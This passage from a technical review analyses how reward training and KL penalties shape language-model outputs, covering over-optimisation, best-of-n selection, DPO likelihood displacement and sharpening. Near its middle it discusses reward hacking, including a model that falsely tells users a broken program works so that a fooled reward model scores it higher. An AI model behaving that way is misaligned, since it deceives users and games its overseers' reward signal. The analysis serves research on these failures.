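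This optimum stays fairly close to the reference model. If the reference model gets a question right with probability *a*, the divergence can't exceed −ln *a*, which is 2.3 nats for a model that is right one time in ten. The optimum also can't make any kind of text more than 1/*a* times as common. If that model switches languages mid-sentence in one reply out of a million, the optimum for this question does so in at most one out of a hundred thousand. If a model trained on right-or-wrong rewards writes strange text much more often than such a bound allows, the cause must be something other than the optimum.

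Dymetman argues that real training may well miss the true optimum. A model has to coordinate its choices at every token to reproduce the reference model's spread over all correct replies, but it can write one correct reply repeatedly just by memorising it. As β shrinks, a small gain in accuracy outweighs any loss of variety, so a model that can't represent the optimum drifts toward repeating one memorised reply.

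He illustrates this with a tiny model that writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three and sees only the previous token. A sequence counts as correct if its first and last tokens match, but the model can't see the first token when it writes the last. At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token three times. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. Entropy at the smallest β was 0.04 nats, compared with about 2.0 for the reference model restricted to correct sequences. A version that could represent the optimum also collapsed when β was small, because early training moved it too sharply toward correctness.

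Dymetman calls the general claim a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. With no penalty, every distribution over correct replies is equally optimal, and the reference model matters only as the starting point of training. The objective then does not determine whether the model settles on a likely or an unlikely correct reply.

### A trade-off between reward and likelihood

*A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) makes the seemingly general claim that, in large collections of text from a reward-tuned model, higher average reward comes with lower average log-likelihood under the reference model.

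Their proposition follows from the formula for the optimum. Taking logarithms gives ln π(*y*) = ln *p*(*y*) + *r*(*y*)/β − ln *Z*. If the tuned model writes *N* texts, the average of ln π(*y*) over them will almost certainly be close to minus the entropy of π when *N* is large. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance of missing by more than a given margin, and that bound shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*. For transformers, the usual design of language models, they prove that it shrinks exponentially. So with high probability

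average of ln *p*(*y*) + (average of *r*(*y*))/β ≈ ln *Z* − entropy of π.

The right-hand side is constant for a given tuned model. So if two collections satisfy the relation and one has an average log-likelihood one nat higher, its average reward must be lower by β. In the four-reply example with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 5, the average log-likelihood is −2.82 and the average reward is 2.74, which add up to −0.08. The right-hand side is 1.22 − 1.30, also −0.08.

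The relation also holds for models trained without an explicit reward. Any tuned model is the optimum for some reward, which we can calculate from the ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's. But if training fell short of the optimum, this implied reward may differ from the actual reward model's scores.

They first tested the proposition on an invented model with 1,000 possible strings. They drew the tuned model's probabilities at random, distorted them to make a reference model, and computed rewards from the ratio of the two. They then assembled 1,000 collections of 100,000 strings, deliberately spread over ten bands of average log-likelihood. Among the collections that were typical of the tuned model, average reward and average log-likelihood had a correlation of −0.92, but across individual strings the rank correlation between the two was 0.43. The typical collections were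 also more probable under the tuned model than the others, by a factor of about 10⁸⁴ at the median.

The second test used a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had tuned with RLHF for helpfulness, along with its original reward model and reference model. Tan and colleagues combined five ways of truncating the distribution with five temperatures, from 0.5 to 1.5, to get 25 sampling schemes. With each scheme they generated two replies to each of 1,000 prompts, then resampled those 2,000 replies 2,000 times, which produced 50,000 collections in all. Average log-likelihood and average reward had a correlation of −0.93 across collections, while the rank correlation between log-likelihood and reward across single texts was +0.38.

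In Simpson's paradox, a relation that holds across individuals reverses across groups. Suppose that cool sampling produces two replies with log-likelihoods of −60 and −140 and rewards of 3.0 and 0.6, while hot sampling produces two with log-likelihoods of −70 and −150 and rewards of 3.2 and 0.8. Across the four replies, likelier text tends to earn more reward. But the hot pair has a lower average log-likelihood than the cool pair, −110 against −100, and a higher average reward, 2.0 against 1.8. Averaging removes the large differences between replies and leaves only the small difference between the sampling schemes. The Llama results showed the same reversal, with hotter sampling giving lower average log-likelihood and higher average reward.

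The proposition alone can't produce the reversal, although Tan and colleagues attribute it to the proposition. When collections are drawn independently from one fixed model, the correlation between two averages is the same as the correlation between the two quantities across single texts. Ordinary collections from one sampling scheme would therefore show no reversal. Both averages would stay close to fixed values, and any remaining variation would follow the single-text pattern. The trade-off appeared in the toy test because the researchers built collections with unusual log-likelihoods and then looked at the typical ones, and in the Llama test because they changed the temperature.

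The −0.93 is also weaker evidence than 50,000 independent points would be. Each collection was 200,000 draws from the same 2,000 replies, so collections drawn under the same scheme must have had nearly identical averages. There are effectively about 25 data points, all from one model and one set of prompts.

Log-likelihood was a total for the whole text, so length is a possible confound. If sampling at higher temperatures produced longer replies and the reward model scored longer replies higher, the same downward slope could appear with no change in likelihood per token. A repeat with a DPO-tuned model based on Mistral 7B gave −0.97, but the reward there was a ratio with the reference model's probability in the denominator, so part of the negative relation follows from how the reward was defined.

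Most importantly, the result compares collections from an already tuned model, not text from before and after tuning, so it doesn't show that reward training lowers likelihood. The same equation holds for the four-reply model that earned 2 points for A (−0.44 + 1.89 = 1.70 − 0.25), although tuning made its text more likely. The single-text correlation is a better clue to the effect of more reward pressure, because the covariance of reward and surprisal determines whether likelihood rises or falls. Taken at face value, the correlation of +0.38 suggests that pushing this model further would raise likelihood. It is only a hint, because the figure pools different prompts and temperatures, and whole-text likelihood depends heavily on length.

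### Best-of-*n* selection

A developer can also spend KL divergence without training anything. In best-of-*n* selection, the reference model writes *n* replies and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. The kept replies follow a new distribution, whose divergence from the reference model is at most

ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

This follows from ranking all possible replies by reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a random reply is equally likely to land anywhere on it. The best of *n* replies has density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ at position *u*. The average logarithm of that density over the best replies is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.64 nats for *n* = 4, 1.84 for *n* = 16 and 5.91 for *n* = 1,000.

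*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) treats the expression as an upper bound and gives a corresponding upper bound for the forward direction, *n* − 1 − ln *n*. At *n* = 16, the forward bound is 12.2 nats, far more than the 1.84 from the first expression, because selection almost never keeps the replies that rank near the bottom.

The true divergence can be well below the bound when a few replies carry most of the probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the divergence levels off while the bound keeps growing. The same happens with the four replies when their rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 5. The best of 1,000 samples is then almost always D, and the divergence is 4.60 nats. Drawing more samples can raise it to at most 4.61, the divergence of always writing D.

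Experiments had found best-of-*n* surprisingly competitive, and sometimes better than reinforcement learning at the same divergence. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved that as texts get longer, best-of-*n* becomes equivalent to the optimum of penalised reward training, if *n* is the exponential of the allowed KL divergence. The proof assumes that the model picks every token independently of the others and that the reward is a sum over tokens, though they acknowledge that neither is true of real systems. They also proved, more generally, that any method with nearly the best possible reward for its divergence must produce nearly the same distribution as the optimum.

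The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the divergence, so large divergences are impractical. The bound above implies that a divergence of 10 nats on a reply takes at least about 60,000 samples, and 20 nats takes at least about 1.3 billion. Reinforcement learning does not have this limit, because each update changes the model that generates the next batch of samples.

For short texts, the two methods can also differ in average reward and surprisal at the same divergence. In the example, choosing the best of four replies gives a divergence of 0.47 nats, an average reward of 1.22 and an average surprisal of 1.67. The optimum with the same divergence, at β of about 1.45, has an average reward of 1.51 and an average surprisal of 1.81, because it writes D 18% of the time, compared with 4% for best-of-four.

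Best-of-*n* can make a reply at most *n* times as likely as it was, because the reply must first appear among the *n* samples. A KL penalty limits only the average log-ratio, so it allows a very large increase for one rare reply if the reward is high enough. Best-of-*n* also depends only on the order of the rewards. If a faulty reward model gave D a score of 50 instead of 5, best-of-four would still return it 4% of the time, while the KL-penalised optimum at β = 1 would return it almost every time.

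## Strange text from over-optimised rewards and preference training

Real reward models do make errors like that faulty score of 50, especially on text unlike their training data. They are trained on human choices between fairly ordinary outputs. Those choices give almost no information about very different strings, so the scores for such strings are more or less accidental, and some are high. Once a few samples get a mistakenly high score, training makes similar samples more common. The reference model rarely writes that sort of text, so the tuned model's output usually becomes less likely under the reference model.

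### Over-optimised summaries

The best-known example comes from Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, using a reward model trained on people's choices between two summaries of the same post. The reward included a KL penalty for drifting from the initial supervised model, partly to keep the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on.

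They then trained a series of models with different penalties against an early version of the reward model, and asked people to compare the output with the original posters' summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

The paper prints eight samples from a model whose KL divergence from the supervised model had reached 250. The model's summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with a rude demand for a change of policy. All eight samples contain "negatively effecting", three question marks in a row and a misspelling of "thought", but they still give the rough gist of each post.

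The summaries' average surprisal under the supervised model can't be lower than their KL divergence from it, so they averaged at least 250 nats each, assuming the KL figure is in nats, as is usual. The summaries had at most 48 tokens, so this is at least 5.2 nats per token. Human web text averaged about half that in Holtzman's test with GPT-2 Large, although the scoring models and texts differ.

More generally, a model's text has certainly become less likely once the KL divergence exceeds the reference model's entropy, which is the average surprisal at the start of training. The eight samples are also very similar to one another, so this model's text seems to have become both less varied and less likely, like that of the four-reply model at β = 0.5.

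Likelihood was a poor guide to quality even in the models people liked. Stiennon and colleagues found that, for pairs of summaries from the models trained on human feedback, the supervised model's log-probability agreed with people's choices at most 50% of the time, compared with 62% for the reward models.

### True quality against KL divergence

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall more carefully. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the "gold" reward. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of replies that this model had labelled. They then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold reward.

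The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold reward followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *bd*) for best-of-*n*, and

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where *a* and *b* are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. Roughly, *a* sets how fast quality improves at the start, and *b* sets how strongly over-optimisation drags it down. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. In best-of-*n*, quality is back to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and in reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times.

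They found both formulas by trial and error, but the best-of-*n* formula, fitted on up to 1,000 samples (6 nats of KL divergence), still held at 60,000 samples (10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near zero KL divergence, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so a given number of nats doesn't mean the same amount of over-optimisation in both.

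Random error alone does not explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose that the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings half a point of quality on average, so quality rises more slowly than the proxy score but does not fall. Gao and colleagues therefore expect that most of the decline comes from the reward model failing on text outside its training distribution. This explanation fits the summaries well, but they inferred it from the shape of the curves, not from the wording of the replies.

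Preference-training methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model, show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to those in the dataset. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to these curves with newer models and asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In a simplified setting with normally distributed rewards, they proved that the gain in true reward is at most

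σ √(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *K* is the allowed KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards and *p* is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. Even with *p* = 1, the data term is 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the largest possible gain by only 37%, if the KL budget grows to match.

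Their experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold reward grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, the logarithm of *M* fitted the growth practically as well as the square root of that logarithm (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the slow growth is better established than the exact curve.

The study confirms the dependence on KL divergence and data, but it is a weak test for strange text. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted replies that the reference model had already written, up to 8,192 for each prompt. A style that the reference model uses once in a million replies would almost never appear among them, but reinforcement learning can move a model towards it gradually.

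### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A KL penalty should discourage such drift, and it does for many kinds of error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that it can fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They treat the measured reward as true quality plus an error. If the measured reward is heavy-tailed over the reference model's replies, some tuned model gets an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero. When true quality is light-tailed, that model is no better than the reference model.

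The tuned model can raise its average reward by writing replies with enormous reward errors on rare occasions. Suppose the reference model produces replies with an error of *x* with probability 1/*x*³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ˣ in the light-tailed case. The tuned model writes these replies just often enough to add ten points to the average reward, and otherwise behaves like the reference model.

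| Tail | Error *x* | How often the tuned model writes such replies | Gain in average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.15 |
| Heavy | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 0.0003 |
| Light | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| Light | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10.0 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the same gain requires less KL divergence as the errors become more extreme, whereas with light-tailed errors it requires about 10 nats however extreme the errors are. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the true quality of the KL-penalised optimum grows without limit as the penalty shrinks.

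The heavy-tailed failure would be hard to detect from average likelihood. If the rare replies were 100 nats less likely than normal ones under the reference model, producing them 1% of the time would raise average surprisal by only one nat per reply. Yet a reader who got one of these replies would find it very strange.

The researchers tested two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. Both appeared to have light-tailed reward distributions. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed, but its scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. The researchers also searched directly for token strings that Starling scores highly. The highest-scoring string they found was 133 tokens long and had a log-likelihood of about −1,340 under Llama 2-chat. That is about −10 per token, close to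 what each token would get if all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary were equally likely.

The search found high-scoring gibberish, but writing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A KL penalty of any normal size would outweigh that gain and stop the model from writing gibberish that often.

Catastrophic failure is therefore possible in theory, but the test on two reward models found little sign of it. The theorem also shows only that such tuned models exist, not that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow. The problem can't occur if the reward has an upper limit, as it does with right-or-wrong checks. But real errors are probably not independent of quality, so the reassuring theorem doesn't strictly apply either.

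### Degenerate text with high likelihood

Over-optimised text can also be probable. Suppose a program scores text by how positive it sounds and gives its highest score to "superb" repeated 50 times. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy writes that every time. The first "superb" might have a surprisal of 9 nats under a reference model, the second 6 and the third 3. After that the loop is easy to predict, so the other 47 might average 0.1. The total is 22.7 nats, or 0.45 per token. The text is therefore far more likely per token than human writing, although no reviewer would write it.

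In *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024) ran a purer version of this experiment, using likelihood itself as the reward. They gave Llama 2 7B the first 64 tokens of a Wikipedia passage and had it write up to 320 more. The reward was the continuation's average log-likelihood per token under a frozen copy of the original model. They then used Llama 2 70B-chat to judge whether a person could have written each text.

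| Source of the text | Average log-likelihood per token under the original model | Share judged human |
|---|---|---|
| Human | −1.95 | 0.73 |
| Original model, ordinary sampling | −2.28 | 0.20 |
| Trained to maximise likelihood | −0.19 | 0.01 |
| Trained to match human likelihood | −1.94 | 0.33 |

Training the model to maximise likelihood made it repeat itself. Given the opening of an article about a historic house in Illinois, it wrote half a sentence and then copied the opening over and over. GPT-2 did almost exactly the same under beam search, which looks for high-likelihood text during generation. Here, the model had learned to produce such text through training.

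The solution was to change the objective to maximising −(*R*(*y*) − *R*(*h*))², where *R*(*y*) is the reward for the model's text and *R*(*h*) is the reward for the human continuation of the same prompt. This penalises overshooting the human score as much as falling short of it, so a loop with a log-likelihood near zero gets a low reward. The model can score well without reproducing the human wording.

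This made average likelihood almost exactly match that of human text, but the judge still classified only 33% of the results as human. Carefully tuned temperature and nucleus sampling did about as well without extra training, with an average log-likelihood of −1.96 and 33% classified as human. The judge is also crude, since it classified only 73% of the real human text as human, and Rita and colleagues trust it mainly to spot extreme failures.

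They also tested a real sentiment reward. Llama 2 7B completed positive film reviews from their first ten tokens, and a small classifier scored how positive the result was. Human reviews had an average reward of 2.01, and the share judged human was 0.73. Without a KL penalty, the model's average reward was 2.96, but the share judged human fell to 0.09. With a penalty of β = 0.1, the reward was 2.52 and the share was 0.74, slightly above that for human reviews. Matching the human reward gave a reward of 1.97 and a share of 0.68.

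But removing the penalty doesn't always ruin the text. When the same researchers trained a model to summarise Reddit posts with a stronger reward model and no penalty, the judge rated 98% of the summaries natural. They suggest that the quality of the reward model may explain this. If a reward model has fewer errors that are easy to find, the search has less to exploit, so the penalty probably matters most when the reward model is weak.

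### How preference training displaces likelihood

DPO can also lower likelihood, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Its loss depends only on the difference between two changes in log-likelihood, that of the chosen reply and that of the rejected reply, each measured relative to the reference model. This difference can grow while both replies become less likely, as long as the rejected reply's log-likelihood falls more. The lost probability must then go to replies that are in neither the chosen nor the rejected set. Researchers often call this likelihood displacement.

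If every reply had its own score, a small training step would always make the chosen reply more likely. In a neural network, replies share parameters, so a change that makes the rejected reply less likely also affects similar replies, often including the chosen one.

An invented model has two adjustable weights, one for formal wording and one for slang. The rejected reply is entirely formal, the chosen reply is half formal and half slang, and a third reply, which isn't in the training data, is entirely slang. Training favours the chosen reply by lowering the weight for formal wording and raising the weight for slang by the same amount. The two changes cancel for the chosen reply, while the rejected reply's score falls by 2 and the third reply's score rises by 2. Each reply's new probability is its reference probability times the exponential of its change in score, rescaled so that the three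 probabilities add up to one.

| | Change in score | Slang rare: before | Slang rare: after | Slang common: before | Slang common: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen reply | 0 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Rejected reply | −2 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Third reply | +2 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Average surprisal of the model's replies under the reference model (nats) | | 0.94 | 1.62 | 1.03 | 0.74 |

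The gap between *c* and *r* is 2 in both cases, so with β = 0.1 the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60 each time. The chosen reply also becomes less likely in both cases. More training in the same direction would widen the gap and lower the loss further, while the chosen reply's probability kept falling.

But the model's own text becomes stranger only when slang is rare, because probability then moves to a reply that the reference model seldom wrote, and average surprisal rises. When slang is common, probability moves to the reply that the reference model already preferred, and average surprisal falls. A drop in the likelihood of the training replies therefore does not prove that the model has started writing improbable text. Strangeness depends on how likely the new model's replies are under the reference model, but training logs usually record how likely the dataset's replies are under the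 new model.

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested whether the drop in the likelihood of the chosen replies does any harm. Some developers, including those of Llama 3.1, add an imitation term to the loss to keep this likelihood from falling. Shi and colleagues trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO and two related methods, with six settings for each. They tracked the average log-likelihood per token of the chosen replies under the model in training. To measure quality, they used a reward model to compare the trained model's answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

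The models that gave the chosen replies the highest likelihood weren't the best. A quadratic fitted the relationship between likelihood and quality with about 25% less error than a straight line. High likelihood went with better recall of facts, while somewhat lower likelihood went with more varied answers and better results on new prompts. Moderate displacement may therefore be harmless or even useful.

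Shi and colleagues also describe two signs that likelihood has fallen too far. One is that entropy among the ten most likely next tokens starts to fall while the chosen replies are still losing probability, which suggests that probability is concentrating on other tokens. The other is that the most likely tokens' share of the total probability falls. The model then samples unlikely tokens more often, and its output becomes more random and may switch languages partway through. This second sign is closer to a measure of strange text than the likelihood of the chosen replies is, because it reflects what the model will write. The quality scores are less certain because they come from a reward model, which could have errors of its own.

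### What a KL penalty prevents

Some people who work on these models think that a KL penalty keeps sentences fluent but does little to stop reward hacking in good prose. The arithmetic mostly supports them. The penalty adds up over tokens, and gibberish incurs a large penalty at almost every word. If a tuned model always wrote the string from Kwa's search, its KL divergence from Llama 2-chat would be about 1,340 nats, which at β = 0.05 would lower its reward by 67 points.

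Now suppose that the reference model tells a user that a broken program works in one reply out of a thousand, and that the tuned model always does so, in the words the reference model would have used in those replies. The divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and the penalty is 0.35 points. The penalty for the gibberish is nearly 200 times as large. An easily fooled reward model would give the false claim enough extra reward to outweigh the 0.35-point penalty.

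Some experimental evidence also supports this. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty let the model reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty therefore seems to have steered training toward changes that raised the proxy reward with little divergence but didn't improve quality. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

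The penalty still gives some protection against fluent hacking. In the same experiments it worked like early stopping, and stopping near the peak of the gold curve avoids much of the later damage, whatever form the damage takes. A high enough β would also make the penalty on the false claim about the program larger than the reward it gains. But it would hold back helpful changes of similar size too, because the penalty depends only on a change's size in nats.

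Low likelihood under the reference model is therefore useful for detecting garbled output like the Reddit summaries, but almost useless for detecting the false claim about the program. In a 300-token reply, the extra 6.9 nats average out to 0.02 nats per token, far less than the ordinary variation between replies.

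## When reward training narrows a model to its likeliest text

After reward training, a model's replies to mathematics and programming problems are often more likely under the original model, and more similar to one another, than they were before. Researchers call this sharpening, because training moves probability onto replies that were already likely. It is the main evidence against the idea that reward training makes a model's text improbable.

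### Rewarding likelihood itself

The purest case is a reward equal to the reference model's own log-likelihood, ln *p*(*y*). Putting it into the formula for the optimum gives

π\*(*y*) = *p*(*y*)ᵅ / Σ *p*(*z*)ᵅ, with α = 1 + 1/β,

where the sum runs over all possible replies *z*. This is the power distribution. It raises the probability of every whole reply to a power above one, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

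At β = 1 the power is 2, so the four replies' probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.49, 0.04, 0.0081 and 0.0001. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives A a probability of 0.91 and D about 0.0002. Average surprisal under the reference model falls from 0.83 to 0.48 nats. At β = 1/3 the power is 4, A's probability rises to 0.993, and average surprisal falls to 0.37 nats.

Training with negative surprisal as the reward can't make text less likely, whatever the starting probabilities. Whether text becomes more or less likely depends on the covariance of reward and surprisal, which here equals minus the variance of surprisal. It is therefore never positive, and it is zero only if all replies are equally likely.

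### Sampling from the power distribution without training

Developers normally reward correct answers rather than likelihood. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) asked how much of the benefit of reward training they could get from likelihood alone. They sampled replies from the power distribution of an existing model, with α = 4 and no further training, and compared the results with those of the same model after training with GRPO.

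Sampling at a temperature of 1/α differs from sampling from the power distribution because temperature acts on one token at a time, not on whole replies. Suppose a model starts a solution with "Factor" 40% of the time and always continues the same way. The other 60% of the time it starts with "Try", followed by one of three equally likely continuations, so each complete "Try" reply has a probability of 0.2. With α = 2, the power distribution gives "Factor" a weight of 0.4², or 0.16, and "Try" a weight of 3 × 0.2², or 0.12, so "Factor" comes up 57% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the opening words instead, which gives weights of 0.16 and 0.36, so "Factor" comes up only 31% of the time. The power distribution favours openings that lead to one very probable reply over openings that lead to many moderately probable ones.

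Nobody can calculate the power distribution directly for a real model, because that would require summing over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it by repeated revision. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. A program then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares the two versions under *p*⁴, correcting for how likely the model is to propose each one. It keeps the new version if it scores higher, and sometimes even if it scores lower. After ten rounds, the model writes the next block. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this took nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

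The table gives the percentage of problems that each method solved with a single reply. The programming problems are the 164 in HumanEval.

| Model and test | Starting model | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
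| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On mathematics, power sampling came within four points of GRPO for both Qwen models. Low temperature alone produced most of power sampling's gain over the base model, including 19 of the 25 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Power sampling did much better than GRPO on programming with Phi-3.5-mini, but this is weak evidence about reward training in general, because that GRPO run barely improved mathematics and made programming worse.

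Karan and Du also scored the MATH500 replies under the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The GRPO replies clustered tightly at the highest average log-likelihood per token. Replies from power sampling scored slightly lower and varied more, and the original model's replies scored lower still. The GRPO replies averaged 671 tokens against 600 for the original model's, so their total surprisal is lower only if their surprisal per token is more than about 11% lower.

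Later tests of power sampling gave mixed results. *Power-SMC* (2026) samples from the same distribution by a faster method, and matched or beat the original sampler in 13 of 16 settings. But *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested Karan and Du's method with Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, and found little benefit. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling and ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6 both solved 10%. On 30 problems from 2025, power sampling solved 13.8%, greedy search 13.3% and ordinary sampling 9.6%. Power sampling also raised the share of replies that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Searching for likely text seems to produce the same repetitive loops in reasoning as it does in stories and news.

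*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) more directly compared sharpening a model with rewarding correct answers, using reinforcement learning for both on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Sharpening gave limited gains and unstable training, while rewarding correct answers could bring much larger and steadier gains. Likelihood evidently helps predict whether an answer is correct, but checking the answer adds information that likelihood doesn't contain.

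### Why training favours common correct replies

The exact optimum for a right-or-wrong reward keeps the correct replies in their original proportions, so it isn't a power distribution. But in practice, training often favours the likelier correct replies.

Reward training narrows a model partly because it can reinforce only what the model has sampled. If a correct reply has a probability of 0.01, a batch of 8 samples includes it 8% of the time, and a batch of 32 includes it 28% of the time. A correct reply with a probability of one in a million would appear in about one of every 31,000 batches of 32. GRPO subtracts the batch's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If all 32 replies are wrong, every result is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question.

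Common correct replies can pull ahead even with unlimited sampling. Imagine a model with a separate adjustable score for every possible reply. The update rule in *CE-GPPO* (2025), applied to this model, raises the score of reply *y* by

η π(*y*) *A*(*y*),

where η is the size of the step and *A*(*y*), the advantage, is the reply's reward minus the average reward. Two correct replies have the same advantage, so the score of the commoner one rises faster.

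Suppose B and D are the correct replies, with starting probabilities of 0.20 and 0.01. If training follows the update rule in tiny steps until the model is right 99% of the time, B ends up about 760 times as common as D. At the exact optimum, it would be 20 times as common. Average surprisal under the reference model is 1.61 nats after this training and 1.75 at the optimum. Both are above the initial 0.83, because the most common reply before training was wrong. Training can therefore narrow the model to its likeliest correct reply and still make its text less likely under the reference model.

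### Success over many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for replies lost in training by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled replies is correct. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries has a 92% chance of solving it within 256. If training reduces the rate to once in 10,000, that chance falls to 2.5%, while the chance of solving it in a single attempt falls by less than one percentage point.

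The study compared base models, mainly Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, with versions that other researchers had trained on mathematics using GRPO and a reward for correct answers only. Both versions used the same prompts, a temperature of 0.6 and nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.95. The tuned models did better on single attempts, but the base models overtook them once both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on mathematics with images gave similar results.

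They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection, with no KL penalty, and tracked the percentage solved during training.

| Problems and attempts | Base model | After 150 steps | After 450 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems, 1 attempt | 9.9 | 26.1 | 42.5 |
| Training problems, 256 attempts | 67.2 | 66.3 | 64.3 |
| New Omni-MATH problems, 1 attempt | 10.2 | 25.1 | 28.3 |
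| New Omni-MATH problems, 256 attempts | 69.1 | 68.3 | 63.9 |
| MATH500, 1 attempt | 34.5 | 74.4 | 76.3 |
| MATH500, 256 attempts | 96.2 | 97.2 | 95.4 |

After 450 training steps, the model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 new Omni-MATH problems than before training when given 256 attempts at each. The loss was small after 150 steps, and on MATH500 the trained and original models performed about the same throughout. In these runs, the narrowing was gradual and much smaller than the gain on single attempts.

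A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, so the researchers read the models' working on the hardest solved problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both models had solved 25 of these. The base model produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of them, and the tuned model did for 23, so guessing doesn't explain the base model's success.

The likelihood test in the same study is much smaller. Yue and colleagues picked two problems at random from AIME 2024, sampled 16 replies to each from Qwen2.5-7B and from a GRPO-trained version, and measured the perplexity of the replies under the base model. The trained model's replies fell in the lower part of the perplexity range of the base model's own replies. This is consistent with sharpening, but the test covers only two problems. The larger MATH500 comparison by Karan and Du is better evidence, and it also supports sharpening.

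Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model could already generate the tuned model's reasoning. On AIME 2024, the tuned model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and the base model solved those 19 plus four more. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved all but one of the 20 that the tuned model solved. Such results depend on the number of attempts, and the researchers acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution.

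Raising a narrowed model's sampling temperature makes its output more varied, but apparently doesn't bring back all the correct replies that training made rare. On one test, AMC23, raising the tuned model's temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 increased its entropy from 0.22 to about the base model's 0.47. The tuned model then did slightly better over many attempts but still fell short of the base model.

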